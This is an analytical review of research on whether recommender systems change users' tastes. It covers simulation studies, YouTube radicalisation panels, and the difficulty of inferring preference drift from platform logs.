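A simulation that cannot forecast might still help rule out ideas. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), Karl Krauth and colleagues argue this about performance: success in a simulation is weak evidence that a recommender will work on a real platform, but failure is strong evidence that it won't. Academic researchers usually develop recommenders for general use, so one that can't cope with simple artificial users is as suspect as a learning algorithm that can't fit a toy dataset.

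The argument doesn't carry over well to drift. In a performance test, a better algorithm could have passed, so we learn something about an algorithm when it fails. But drift in a simulation depends heavily on the update rule, which the programmer chose. Even random recommendations eventually fail with Jiang and colleagues' self-reinforcing users, and every policy passes with Chaney and colleagues' users, whose tastes are fixed, so we learn nothing about the policy from either result.

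Krauth and colleagues' own experiments show that a recommender can do better on a performance test by changing users' tastes, which a drift test ought to count as a failure. They ran recommenders in two versions of a simulated world that differed only in whether users' tastes could change. In the changing version, each recommendation raised the user's preference for that item's topic and lowered it for the others, although users also got bored if they saw too much of one topic. One very simple recommender offered everyone the items with the highest average ratings. When tastes stayed fixed, it did no better than chance. When tastes could change, users rated its recommendations much more highly over time because it had moved their tastes toward a few topics. The average preference for each topic started at about 3 on a five-point scale, and two topics ended above 4.5.

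A comparative version of the rule is easier to defend. Designers have a reason to distrust a policy if it shifts tastes much further than another that serves the same simulated users about as well, and if this holds under many plausible update rules. Carroll and colleagues took a step towards this test by comparing penalised and unpenalised policies, but they used only one update rule.

### Newer frameworks and what they find

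Two recent simulation frameworks from one team correct some of these faults. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, October 2025) introduced an open-source program. Barlacchi and colleagues published the extended version described earlier, with its code, in February 2026. Both versions retrain the recommender every simulated month and compare algorithms on the same users, with seven algorithms in the 2025 version and eight in the 2026 version. Both also report several measures, including the average overlap across all possible pairs of users, so researchers do not have to choose which users to pair.

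The simulations start from real records. The 2025 version uses the Amazon purchases of 2,191 regular buyers, drawn from 2018 to 2022 data that American consumers volunteered to researchers. The 2026 version uses records from 1,021 Amazon customers and the 2006 to 2008 listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The "items" are broad: product categories such as coffee or vitamins on Amazon, and artists on Last.fm.

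Barlacchi and colleagues measure individual diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone has consumed each of their items equally often and approaches 1 when a few of those items account for nearly all of their consumption. In the 2025 results, users who accepted more recommendations spread their purchases more evenly. Moving from never accepting to always accepting lowered the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the algorithm. But purchases across the whole population mostly became more concentrated on popular categories. Whether users grew more alike also depended on the algorithm, as the average overlap between users rose by as much as 110% under one and fell by as much as 33% under another.

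The 2026 results show a similar contrast at the end of two simulated years, but its size varies. Accepting more recommendations made individual consumption much more evenly spread on Last.fm but only slightly more so on Amazon, where it had the opposite effect with some algorithms at intermediate acceptance rates. Collective concentration generally rose on Amazon and changed little on Last.fm. Barlacchi and colleagues still call the gain in individual diversity illusory, because consumption narrowed over time at every acceptance rate.

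That goes too far. One of those rates was zero, so it is the comparison between rates that isolates the recommender's effect. In that comparison, heavy use of recommendations still generally went with more even consumption. Some of the narrowing over time may also come from the measure. If someone buys coffee and one thing they have never bought before each week, the Gini coefficient for all their purchases so far rises from 0.30 after four weeks to 0.48 after a year, even though their habits haven't changed.

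A lower Gini does not always mean more exploration, either. Barlacchi and colleagues note that one algorithm evened out people's listening among artists they already played, without leading them to new ones.

Neither framework models preference drift directly, because simulated users have no taste separate from their past consumption. When a user chooses unaided, an item's appeal depends on its overall popularity, how concentrated the user's past consumption is, and chance. The user's liking for a particular item affects the choice only through the list of candidates, part of which comes from the user's history. The frameworks can therefore show how past consumption leads to more of the same.

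The 2025 results agree with a real experiment. In 2018, Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar reported that recommendations on a retail site made each person's purchases more diverse but purchases overall less diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues say their results confirm this. But the simulation came seven years after the experiment, so it reproduced a known result, and the two agree only on the direction of the change in purchases. Barlacchi and colleagues ask for validation against long-term data from real users, and acknowledge that their simulated users ignore price, have no brand loyalty and do not seek novelty.

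### Why simulate at all?

The critics in this debate also build simulations. Winecoff, Sun, Lucherini and Narayanan wrote T-RECS, an open-source toolkit for simulating recommenders, and defended the method in a blog post. Lucherini, Sun and colleagues accept in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation* that a simulation describes a model and not a real platform. But it lets researchers separate causes that are hard to separate on a platform, where users and the recommender influence each other for years. Studies of real platforms often look at a single moment and leave out this feedback loop, so they also answer a narrower question than the one people care about.

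This is a good reason to run simulations, but it doesn't make their forecasts reliable. The T-RECS paper makes a stronger claim, that simulation can produce causal discoveries that generalise. Such discoveries are sound within the model, because the researcher controls everything there, but whether they generalise depends on how closely real users resemble the simulated ones. The same four researchers warn in a position paper from that year that simulation studies will add little general knowledge unless the field agrees on common definitions.

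Simulation also has an ethical advantage, because it puts no one at risk, whereas nobody could justify showing people increasingly extreme material for a year to find out whether they come to want it. That does not make the harm any easier to estimate by computer. Researchers can also run some safer tests on people, by reducing their exposure to extreme material and seeing whether their interest in it fades.

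A mechanism that is only possible can still be useful to know about if it gives engineers something to check. Jiang and colleagues' model implies that a platform could keep interests from running to extremes by constantly adding new items and limiting how often anyone sees the same one. This would help only if people's interest is in single videos rather than whole topics, since new football videos would still feed an interest in football. Chaney and colleagues want companies at least to record both what the system recommended and what people did, because without those records it is much harder to separate a person's own taste from the recommender's influence.

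## The case that people's own tastes outweigh the recommender

Some researchers who study real audiences think that much of what people blame on recommenders comes from tastes users already had. Their evidence is mostly about far-right videos on YouTube between 2016 and 2020.

### Supply and demand

Munger and Phillips (2022), in *Right-Wing YouTube*, argue that far-right videos found an audience because some people already wanted them and YouTube made them cheap to supply. Television needs crews, studios and an employer willing to broadcast the result, whereas one person with a webcam can make an hour of political video in an hour. Creators can also earn a living from a share of advertising revenue, payments from viewers to have messages read out during live streams, and donations through outside sites such as Patreon, where the psychologist Jordan Peterson once made more than $33,000 a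 month.

On the demand side, Munger and Phillips point to unemployment, social isolation and the many hours when people can listen to a video but can't read. They also cite research which found that many viewers watched much less news once cable television gave them more channels to choose from. In their account, the recommender helps people find videos they already want. They think it is premature to conclude that the recommender radicalises viewers.

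Munger (2024), in *The YouTube Apparatus*, adds that creators can see the likes and views each video gets, and adapt to them. Because view counts depend partly on what YouTube promotes, the recommender could also change what creators make without changing what anyone wants.

Munger and Phillips counted the views of 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into conservatives, an "alt-right" that was openly white nationalist, and an "alt-lite" in between. Views of the two more extreme groups rose until 2016 and fell steeply from mid-2017, even though those channels were uploading more and YouTube didn't begin demoting far-right videos until January 2019. Munger and Phillips suspect that viewers left as the number of conservative creators closer to their own politics grew. They present this only as a hypothesis that fits the trends, and accept that recommendations may still play a large role.

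The trends are also less certain than they first appear. When Munger and Phillips collected the data again in May 2020, older conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier pattern was hard to see. In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"*, a response to an early draft, Horta Ribeiro (2019) suggested that bans might explain the decline. YouTube had removed the alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views in his data, and their audiences may have followed them to other sites.

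His main objection was that supply and demand cannot explain why people move to more extreme content over time. He and his colleagues had found that many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. But the theory can explain some of that movement, because someone who wanted far-right videos all along would have watched the nearest thing available and switched when a closer match appeared. Comment histories would look the same whether people's tastes had changed or new videos had appeared that better suited their existing tastes. The theory is less able to explain why some people took years to reach channels that had been easy to find from the start.

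### What people watched and how they got there

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) studied how viewers reach extreme videos, using data from 309,813 Americans who let the audience-measurement company Nielsen record their desktop browsing between 2016 and 2019. Far-right viewers remained a small and stable share of YouTube's news audience, while the audience for "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive politics, grew. Viewers of extreme videos watched no more of them late in long sessions than early on, although an increase would be expected if recommendations were leading them on. These viewers also tended to read similar material elsewhere on the web, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues take as a sign that their viewing reflected existing preferences.

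The evidence on how people reached the videos is less clear-cut. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) report that 36% to 41% of the panel's views of anti-woke and far-right videos came from links outside YouTube, and 36% to 39% came from another YouTube video. The second route, which includes recommendations, accounts for a large share of views.

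Hosseinmardi and colleagues also could not see the recommendations that people ignored. If YouTube showed one person two far-right recommendations and another person 200, and each clicked on one, their clicks would look identical in the panel, even though the first person accepted half of the recommendations and the second turned down nearly all of them. The panel also left out phones, which by YouTube's figures accounted for 60% of viewing in January 2018, and its data didn't show whether people were watching a video or had left it playing in a background tab.

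Chen and colleagues closed part of this gap. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that saved each YouTube video page they opened, including its recommendations, usually 20 of them. Chen and colleagues used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The alternative category is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 26% of the time people spent on alternative channels.

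About 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched at least one extremist video. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and that is too few to draw many conclusions about heavy viewers. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same type accounted for 93% of alternative views and 85% of extremist views.

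YouTube rarely recommended alternative or extremist channels beside mainstream news or ordinary videos. Beside an extremist video, however, these channels made up 54% of recommendations and 74% of the recommendations people followed, so viewers chose them more often than their share of the list would predict. This is some of the best evidence for the supply-and-demand view because it compares what people chose with what YouTube offered them.

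Chen and colleagues then looked for "rabbit holes", in which a recommendation leads someone to more extreme content than they would otherwise have found. The researchers applied four conditions, each narrower than the last.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type | 0.07% | 5.4% |
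| The person did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

On a platform as large as YouTube, 3% of people in about four months would be a great many, even if they account for only one visit in 10,000. Chen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. The last two conditions also exclude everyone who had already subscribed, including those who subscribed because of an earlier recommendation. A person who followed one recommendation, subscribed and then watched the channel for years would count once, and only if that first click fell within the study period.

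Links from outside YouTube brought in 52% of views of alternative videos and 47% of views of extremist videos, but also about 41% of views of mainstream news and of everything else. Chen and colleagues collected their data after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, so their data don't show what it recommended before then. Hosseinmardi and colleagues covered the earlier years but did not record recommendations.

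### The amplification paradox

Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations have often been shown more partisan or conspiratorial videos, but data from browsing panels suggest that people do not reach such videos mainly through recommendations. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a simulation in which both findings can be true.

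The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items: 75 far-left, 125 left, 200 centrist, 125 right and 75 far-right. Each item has a utility for each user, which is a number measuring how much that user wants it. Far-left and far-right items have high utility for only a small group of users at each end.

The recommender uses collaborative filtering, which means that it suggests what people with similar histories have consumed. It finds the ten users whose histories are most like the current user's and scores each item as follows:

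score = Σ(similarity of neighbour × 1 if the neighbour consumed the item, otherwise 0) / Σ(similarity of neighbour)

The recommender then uses these scores to offer 20 items the user has not yet consumed. To give it some history, the researchers first let all users choose by taste for an average of 60 rounds. They then pick a user, replace that user's history with a single item and start again.

In one version, the user picks at random from the 20 recommendations, as a crude automated account would. Wherever these users start, the recommender offers them more and more far-left and far-right items. For those who start with a far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rises from about 13%, close to the 12.5% share in the catalogue, to about 17% after 20 steps.

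In the other version, users start with an item from their favourite topic and choose in proportion to utility. Those who start in the centre now rarely see or choose extreme items. On average, users consume no more extreme content than their tastes imply, whatever their starting topic.

The results differ because each choice goes into the history that produces the next recommendations. When a random chooser picks a far-right item, their history becomes slightly more like those of far-right users. Some of those users may then join the ten neighbours and add more far-right items to the recommendations. A person who chooses by taste skips the same item, so their history does not move in that direction.

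The published settings make the influence of users' tastes very strong. Suppose a user exactly in the middle sees 17 centrist items and three far-right ones. That user would pick a far-right item 15% of the time if choosing at random, but less than 0.01% of the time if choosing by taste under these settings. It is therefore not surprising that simulated centrists stay where they are. Real people sometimes click on things outside their usual tastes, out of boredom or because a friend mentioned them.

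### Amplified compared with what?

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also define amplification differently from most audits. They compare what a user consumes with the topic's relative utility, the share of consumption it would have if the user chose by taste from the whole catalogue:

relative utility = total utility of the topic's items / total utility of all items

If left-wing items have a relative utility of 25% for someone, the recommender has amplified them when they make up 50% of what that person consumes and deamplified them when they make up 10%. Comparing consumption with utility is a useful correction to audits that count any rise in extreme recommendations as amplification, regardless of who receives them.

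It also means that part of the reversal comes from how amplification is measured. Users who started on the far right and chose by taste did not see or consume substantially more far-right content than the random choosers did, but they wanted much more of it. The published settings imply that the most right-wing user would choose far-right items about 59% of the time from the full catalogue. The recommender deamplifies far-right content for these users largely because it matches their tastes poorly, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is why such people turn to subscriptions and other websites.

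YouTube seems to have served them better. In Chen and colleagues' data, more than half of the recommendations beside extremist videos led to alternative or extremist channels. The comparison is loose because that figure covers only people already watching such a video, but it suggests that the simulation's results may match the browsing panel data partly for a reason that does not apply to YouTube.

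*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a related result from real user data on films and fan fiction. It compares the share of items with content warnings, such as gore or pornography, in people's histories with the share in lists of 100 recommendations. Personalised algorithms recommended a smaller share than the histories contained, and on the fan fiction data, random recommendations amplified such content most. The study used single lists without user responses, so it doesn't show what would happen over repeated rounds.

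Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simulation to an existence proof. One simple model with reasonable settings can reproduce both sets of findings, so the findings need not contradict each other. They did not test a range of settings, and they do not claim that YouTube works this way. The result does not depend on politics, since the same thing could happen with any niche topic, such as Japanese carpentry.

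### Fixed tastes with a powerful ranking

A recommender can have a large effect on what people consume even if their tastes never change. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) also model users with fixed political positions, but find that some rankings make those users' news consumption more extreme.

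The simulated users prefer articles that match their politics, but they are also more likely to click on articles near the top of the list. Each click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η points. At η = 100, the highest value tested, one click with a like counts as much as 101 clicks without one. People with extreme views like and share more, so they influence the ranking much more. Personalisation then gives far-right and moderate right-wing users the same list. The articles that far-right users promote rise to the top, where moderates click on them more often.

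D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated how people behave from one experiment and tested the prediction in another. Combining strong personalisation with a large reward for likes made participants' choices more extreme and more polarised than a neutral ranking did. The participants were recruited on a research site and chose from short lists of articles, which is very different from scrolling through a feed at home. But the result weakens the argument that stable tastes protect people from a recommender. The simulated users in Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' study consider all 20 recommendations equally, so an item's position has no effect on them.

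### Where the tastes came from

The most serious problem with using the amplification paradox as evidence against drift is that its simulated users, like those in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, have fixed tastes. The result would be the same whether or not real recommendations change what people want. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that models in which recommendations shape preferences could help guide further research.

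Utility-based amplification would have the same blind spot on a real platform if researchers measured it against current tastes. Suppose someone would at first choose far-right videos 5% of the time. After years of recommendations, they would choose them 50% of the time, and they now watch them 40% of the time. A comparison with their current tastes would show the recommender deamplifying far-right videos, even though it has raised the share they watch to eight times what they would originally have chosen. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues scored their simulated users' choices against initial tastes.

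Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show how much can depend on the assumption. In their model, the recommender never suggests harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find harmful items elsewhere. The chance that this happens is:

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × harmful items' share of the user's total preference

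Chee and colleagues prove that if tastes are fixed, the recommendations that get the most clicks always cause the least harm, because the share at the end is constant. If that share is 10%, raising the click rate from 70% to 80% cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 2%. They also show that this guarantee fails when tastes move. If tastes move toward whatever people consume, the recommendations that earned the extra clicks might also raise the share to 20%, and the chance of harm would then be 4%.

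Chen and colleagues had survey answers from late 2018 for 851 of their participants, and hostility toward women in those answers strongly predicted later viewing of alternative channels. Their statistical model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on these channels for people with the lowest hostility scores and 383 minutes for those with the highest, although the uncertainty range for the higher figure is 76 to 1,933 minutes. The attitudes came before the recorded viewing, which fits the supply-and-demand view. However, Chen and colleagues accept that YouTube may have strengthened some people's resentment before 2018, and that the people most open to such recommendations may already have subscribed by 2020.

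Those attitudes also changed little between the surveys. The correlation between people's 2018 and 2020 scores was 0.79 for hostile sexism and 0.92 for racial resentment. Probably few people moved much relative to others, but the correlation would be just as high if everyone had become more resentful by the same amount. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding that people read similar material elsewhere is also ambiguous, because someone who acquired a taste on YouTube could take it to other sites.

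None of this is evidence that YouTube created these tastes. Hostility toward women and minorities is much older than the site, and Munger and Phillips can point to causes of far-right sympathy unrelated to video. The panels are better evidence for their account of who watched extreme channels in the years studied than for any account of how those people came to want them. To settle that question, researchers would need to know what viewers wanted before YouTube began recommending videos to them, but the 2018 survey came 13 years after the site opened.

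## Whether drift can be measured in platform logs

A platform's logs can show what its recommender offered someone and what that person picked, from the day they signed up, which no survey can recreate. Simulations use the same kinds of data, slates and choices, but the logs come from real people. The logs don't record what the person wanted, so researchers have to infer it from the choices. Depending on what they assume about how people choose, they can find drift or no drift in the same log.

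### One log, several readings

Suppose that in January, topic A makes up 30% of the items a platform shows someone and 40% of the items they choose. By June, it makes up 50% of the items shown and 60% of the items chosen. The person consumes more of topic A, but they may not want it any more than before.

The logit choice model offers a way to check. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% share means odds of 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. For a choice between topic A and everything else, the model becomes:

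odds of choosing A = odds of A in the slate × e^(β × (value of A − value of the rest))

The last factor depends only on the person, and dividing the choice odds by the slate odds isolates it. This gives 0.67/0.43, or 1.56, in January and 1.5/1, or 1.50, in June. Consumption rose by 20 percentage points, while the inferred taste hardly changed and if anything weakened. Someone whose taste had stayed at 1.56 would have chosen topic A 61% of the time from the June slates, so the change in the slates is enough to explain the whole rise.

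This reading assumes that the person gave equal attention to every item on the slate. Other assumptions give very different answers from the same choices.

| What the person is assumed to choose from | Ratio in January | Ratio in June | Apparent change in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slate, with equal attention to every item | 1.56 | 1.50 | Almost none |
| The whole catalogue, 30% of which is about A | 1.56 | 3.50 | Much stronger taste for A |
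| The slate, with more attention to the top half | 1.56 | 1.00 | No remaining preference for A |

A researcher without a record of the slates might well choose the second reading and report a large drift that never happened. In the third reading, the recommender spread topic A evenly through the list in January but put all of it in the top half in June, and people give the top half 1.5 times as much attention as the bottom half. Topic A then gets 60% of the person's attention and 60% of their choices, as we would expect from someone who has no preference for or against the topic.

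The ratio also can't separate how strong a taste is from how consistently someone follows it, because the formula multiplies the two together. A rise in the ratio from 1.56 to 2.42 could mean that the gap in value between topic A and the rest had doubled, or that the gap had stayed the same while β doubled, perhaps because the person had stopped clicking at random.

### Learning a taste or changing it

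Even with complete slates and the right choice model, improvements in the recommender can look like preference drift. Suppose a listener is always three times as likely to pick a piano jazz track as any other track, and likes all other music equally, including other jazz. Jazz makes up 30% of the slates throughout. At first a quarter of that jazz is piano jazz, so the listener is on average 1.5 times as likely to pick a jazz track as a non-jazz track. After a few months the recommender has a better estimate of the listener's taste, and all the jazz it offers is piano jazz. The ratio rises to 3, and jazz goes from 39% of the listener's choices to 56%.

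The user's taste for jazz stayed the same while the recommender found the jazz they already liked. An analyst who tracked jazz as a single genre would think the taste had doubled. Another user who really had come to like every kind of jazz twice as much could leave exactly the same record of slates and choices by genre.

Finer labels would solve the problem in this example but are less likely to do so on a real platform, where a recommender can learn patterns nobody has labelled, such as a preference for slow openings or a particular presenter's voice. The analyst would need to know every feature the recommender had learned to use.

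### Other things that look like drift

Average choices can also shift because people leave. Suppose half of a platform's users choose topic A 70% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, for an average of 50%. If half of the second group quit, the average among those who stay rises to 57%, although nobody has changed. Following the same individuals from start to finish removes this error but can introduce another. If the people who tired of topic A quit, the remaining histories will mostly show people who didn't.

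Events outside the platform also affect what people click on. Interest in football rises during a World Cup with or without a recommender, and the recommender will then offer more football because people are clicking on it. A log of that month would show more football recommendations and a stronger apparent taste for football, but not which came first.

Even a change to a button can shift the ratings in a platform's logs. Shahout, Peisakhovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems*, studied Piki, an app that plays 30-second music clips and makes people rate each one before they hear the next. On 21 February 2021, Piki delayed its rating buttons, so that "dislike" became available after 3 seconds, "like" after 6 and "super-like" after 12. Ratings became more negative, since positive ratings now took longer to give than negative ones.

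Piki's users before and after that date weren't all the same people, but the company later ran a randomised test on 1,168 users in which only the delay on the "like" button differed. A longer delay produced fewer likes and more super-likes, apparently because people who had already waited nine seconds didn't mind waiting three more. Someone who had the ratings but didn't know about the timers could easily have concluded that users had become fussier about music.

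Many datasets, including the Nielsen browsing panel, also lack the slates, so researchers can't use them to compare choice odds with slate odds.

### Policies that nobody has tried

Platform logs are least helpful for forecasting drift under a policy that hasn't been launched, which is where a forecast would be most useful. Suppose topic A never took up more than 60% of any user's slate in the log. Under one update rule, interest keeps growing with exposure. Under another, it grows until topic A reaches 60% of the slate, then falls as users get bored. Both rules fit the log equally well, but they make opposite predictions about a policy that fills 90% of the slate with topic A.

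Past recommendations also determine where the log has little data. Stavinova and colleagues point out that each user has responded to only a small part of the catalogue, that popular items are over-represented, and that people interact more with items they would rate highly. A log therefore contains little data on how people respond to things they don't expect to like, and researchers would need that data to predict whether exposure could change their minds.

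### A simulator that companies can check

Some simulators predict the behaviour of real users. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-documented, a Google and YouTube simulation of people signing up for YouTube Music. New users scroll through a list of artists, select the ones they like and press "Done" when they want to stop. The list changes as they go, and YouTube wanted to compare rules for choosing which artists to show.

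Two neural networks produce each simulated user. One was trained on what real users listened to most in their first weeks on the service, and it generates a set of favourite artists. For each artist, the other determines whether the user selects or skips and whether they carry on or stop. Hsu and colleagues connected these users to the real YouTube Music software, so the simulation included everything else in the product that affects what people see.

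They trained the networks on sessions from an existing policy and then simulated a new one, which favoured artists that the user seemed likely to select. YouTube also tested the new policy on real users and later launched it. The table gives the changes relative to the old policy for one region and one device type, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Users | Artists selected | Artists shown |
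|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 200,000 (simulated) | +1.36% (−0.11 to +2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to +3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to +1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to +2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

On both measures, the simulation's estimate was closer to the result after launch than the live experiment's. That's impressive, but the effects are tiny. For selections, neither the simulation nor the launch data showed a change clearly distinguishable from zero. The launch figures also compare one period with another, so they are valid only if user behaviour otherwise stayed the same.

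Hsu and colleagues then tested whether the simulation could rank policies. They took three versions of another policy, each giving a different weight to covering a wide range of artists, and compared the simulation's results with those of a large live test.

| Weight on coverage | Selected: simulated | Selected: live | Shown: simulated | Shown: live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.07% | −0.12% | +0.75% | −0.29% |
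| 0.05 | +0.84% | +0.75% | +0.47% | −0.29% |
| 0.2 | +2.35% | +0.79% | +0.50% | +0.30% |

For selections, the simulation ranked the three versions correctly but made the best one look three times as good as it was. For the number of artists shown, it ranked the 0.001 version highest, but in the live test that version ranked below the 0.2 version. The margins of error are wider than most of the differences between versions. Three versions have only six possible orders, so a random guess would match the live order one time in six. When Hsu and colleagues split the live test into three smaller ones, only one ranked the versions correctly for selections, so small live experiments weren't reliable either.

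They attribute their success to plenty of variety in the training data and to new policies that weren't radically different from the old ones. A policy that might shift people's tastes over a year could easily be too different from the old ones.

More fundamentally, this success doesn't carry over to drift because the simulation covers a single sign-up session and keeps each simulated user's favourite artists fixed throughout. The model allows for changes within the session, such as growing impatience, but has no update rule for musical taste. A good match with the live results therefore supports the choice model but provides no evidence about how taste changes.

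The model's estimates of people's "true" tastes would also hide drift. Hsu and colleagues infer these tastes from listening in the weeks after sign-up, when YouTube Music was already making recommendations. They acknowledge that the early recommendations affect this listening, but expect the effect to shrink as people search for music and the system tries other recommendations. That may be reasonable for predicting sign-up behaviour. But if the recommendations changed what someone liked during those weeks, the model would record the new taste as their original one.

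### Film ratings over time

MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, has the long histories that the YouTube Music study lacks. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen, Pik-Mai Hui and colleagues used those histories to test whether people's viewing narrowed over time and whether taking recommendations increased the narrowing.

Nguyen (2014) summarizes the method on the research group's site. The researchers dropped each person's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had chosen those films to learn about the new user. They also dropped the next three months of ratings, because people might have been rating films they had seen years before. They divided the rest into blocks of ten ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. Then they compared people who had taken recommendations in at least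 half of their blocks with people who had never taken any.

Nguyen et al. found that both the recommendations and the films people rated became narrower over time, though they describe the narrowing of the recommendations as slight. The range of films rated narrowed less for people who took recommendations than for those who ignored them, and the people who took them also gave higher ratings.

The people who ignored recommendations are a baseline, like the runs of Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation in which nobody accepts recommendations. But people in the study chose for themselves whether to follow recommendations, and those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with. The study also measures consumption rather than preferences. Nguyen interprets the narrowing as the natural result of developing preferences, but people might instead rate the famous films of every genre first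 and then move on to less famous films in the genre they had preferred all along.

In a simulation using MovieLens data, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) found that repeated rounds of recommendations substantially reduced the variety of what users were offered (*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*). This can be roughly compared with what Nguyen and colleagues had found in the site's real recommendations six years earlier, because both studies measured variety with film tags. Nguyen and colleagues also found narrowing, but only a slight amount, and that difference in size matters to anyone deciding whether to worry. Narrowing in what a system offers also doesn't show whether users' own choices narrowed, since the people who took recommendations on MovieLens kept more variety than those who didn't.

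### Preference amplification at Facebook

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, put a drift model and a live experiment in the same paper. Three of the four authors worked at Facebook. In their model, the recommender gives each item a score for each user and converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item. The user's actual chance is always a little more extreme than the prediction:

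actual chance = predicted chance + γ × a × r(score), where r(z) = 2.33 × z × e^(−z²)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is influenced. The factor a keeps the result between 0 and 1. It equals the predicted chance of not liking the item if the score is positive, and the predicted chance of liking it if the score is negative. The function r has the same sign as the score and is closer to zero for items the user already has a firm opinion about.

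Suppose γ is 0.5 and an item's score is 0.5. The recommender predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the actual chance is 79%. If the recommender raises its score to match, the actual chance rises to 85%, and the prediction remains too low after every further update. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the items, the recommender's profile of the user becomes more extreme at every step and never converges.

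This formula makes the identification problem part of the simulated user, whose taste is defined as the recommender's current estimate plus a small push in the same direction. An improvement in the estimate and a change in the user are therefore the same event. On a real platform they could be separate events, as they were for the jazz listener.

The simulations used real data only as a starting point. Kalimeris and colleagues took the 50 people with the most ratings from each of two datasets, one of nearly 70,000 MovieLens users and one of 5,400 people who had rated songs for Yahoo. They calculated an initial profile for each person and ran the model for 750 rounds. They tried values of γ from 0.2 to 0.8 but didn't estimate γ from anyone's behaviour, and they compared the simulated paths with their theorem, not with what those people went on to rate. Heavy raters are also an odd choice,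 since people who have rated hundreds of films may have unusually settled tastes.

The live experiment, published in 2021, concerned Facebook videos that a classifier flagged as borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. Facebook selected people for whom such videos had made up, on average, more than 25% of what they saw over a week. It multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these people and left them unchanged for a similar group. Over three weeks, the treated group saw fewer and fewer of the videos compared with the other group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

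Kalimeris and colleagues take this as evidence that echo chambers can make for a bad experience. It is good evidence that the ranking had been showing these people more borderline content than was best for engagement. But the experiment measured recommendations and engagement, and we can't tell from either whether tastes had drifted beforehand or drifted back. The gap between the groups could have grown without any change in taste. People who see fewer of these videos click on fewer of them, so the recommender lowers its estimate of their interest and shows them fewer still, even if they are as likely as before to click on the ones they see. To test for drift, Facebook could have restored the old scores at the end and compared how the two groups responded to the same videos.

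### Opinions inferred from retweets

Chavalarias, Bouchaud and Panahi (2024), in *Can a Single Line of Code Change Society?*, model political opinions rather than tastes. They fit much more of their simulation to data than most researchers do. Their 2023 preprint, *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?*, describes how they used French political tweets from autumn 2021 to estimate users' opinions, how much they posted and shared, and how strongly negative messages attracted them.

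In the model, a person's chance of sharing a message depends on how far it is from their own opinion, and sharing it can change that opinion. People stop following accounts they disagree with too often. The researchers chose two of the settings for unfollowing by hand, but report that the results don't depend on their exact values. They compared a feed in reverse chronological order with three that ranked messages by the predicted chance of a share. Ranking for engagement made opinions more polarised and overexposed users to negative content, by up to 300% under some versions.

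Chavalarias and colleagues couldn't get the slates, the sets of posts Twitter showed each user. A list of the accounts someone followed wouldn't have been a good substitute, because Twitter's ranking might never have shown that person some of those accounts. Instead, they used the network of retweets and quotes as a stand-in for what people saw. They included quotes because people also quote messages they disagree with.

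This is a sensible way to decide who is connected to whom, but a weak basis for measuring change. Retweets depend on both what a person thinks and what Twitter shows them, and this method uses retweets to estimate both. If Twitter had started showing someone more posts from the left, that person would probably have retweeted more of them, and their estimated opinion could have moved left even if they hadn't changed their mind. The calculation at the start of this section needs slate odds from a source other than the choices, because when a researcher reconstructs the slates from the choices, the ratio tends towards 1 whatever the person wants.

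Chavalarias and colleagues also say they validated parts of the model empirically. That makes those parts more believable, but the main results concern how opinions and networks develop together under algorithms the researchers wrote themselves. Correct estimates of how often people post and how much they like negative messages wouldn't show that the model's opinion rule is right when all the parts interact.

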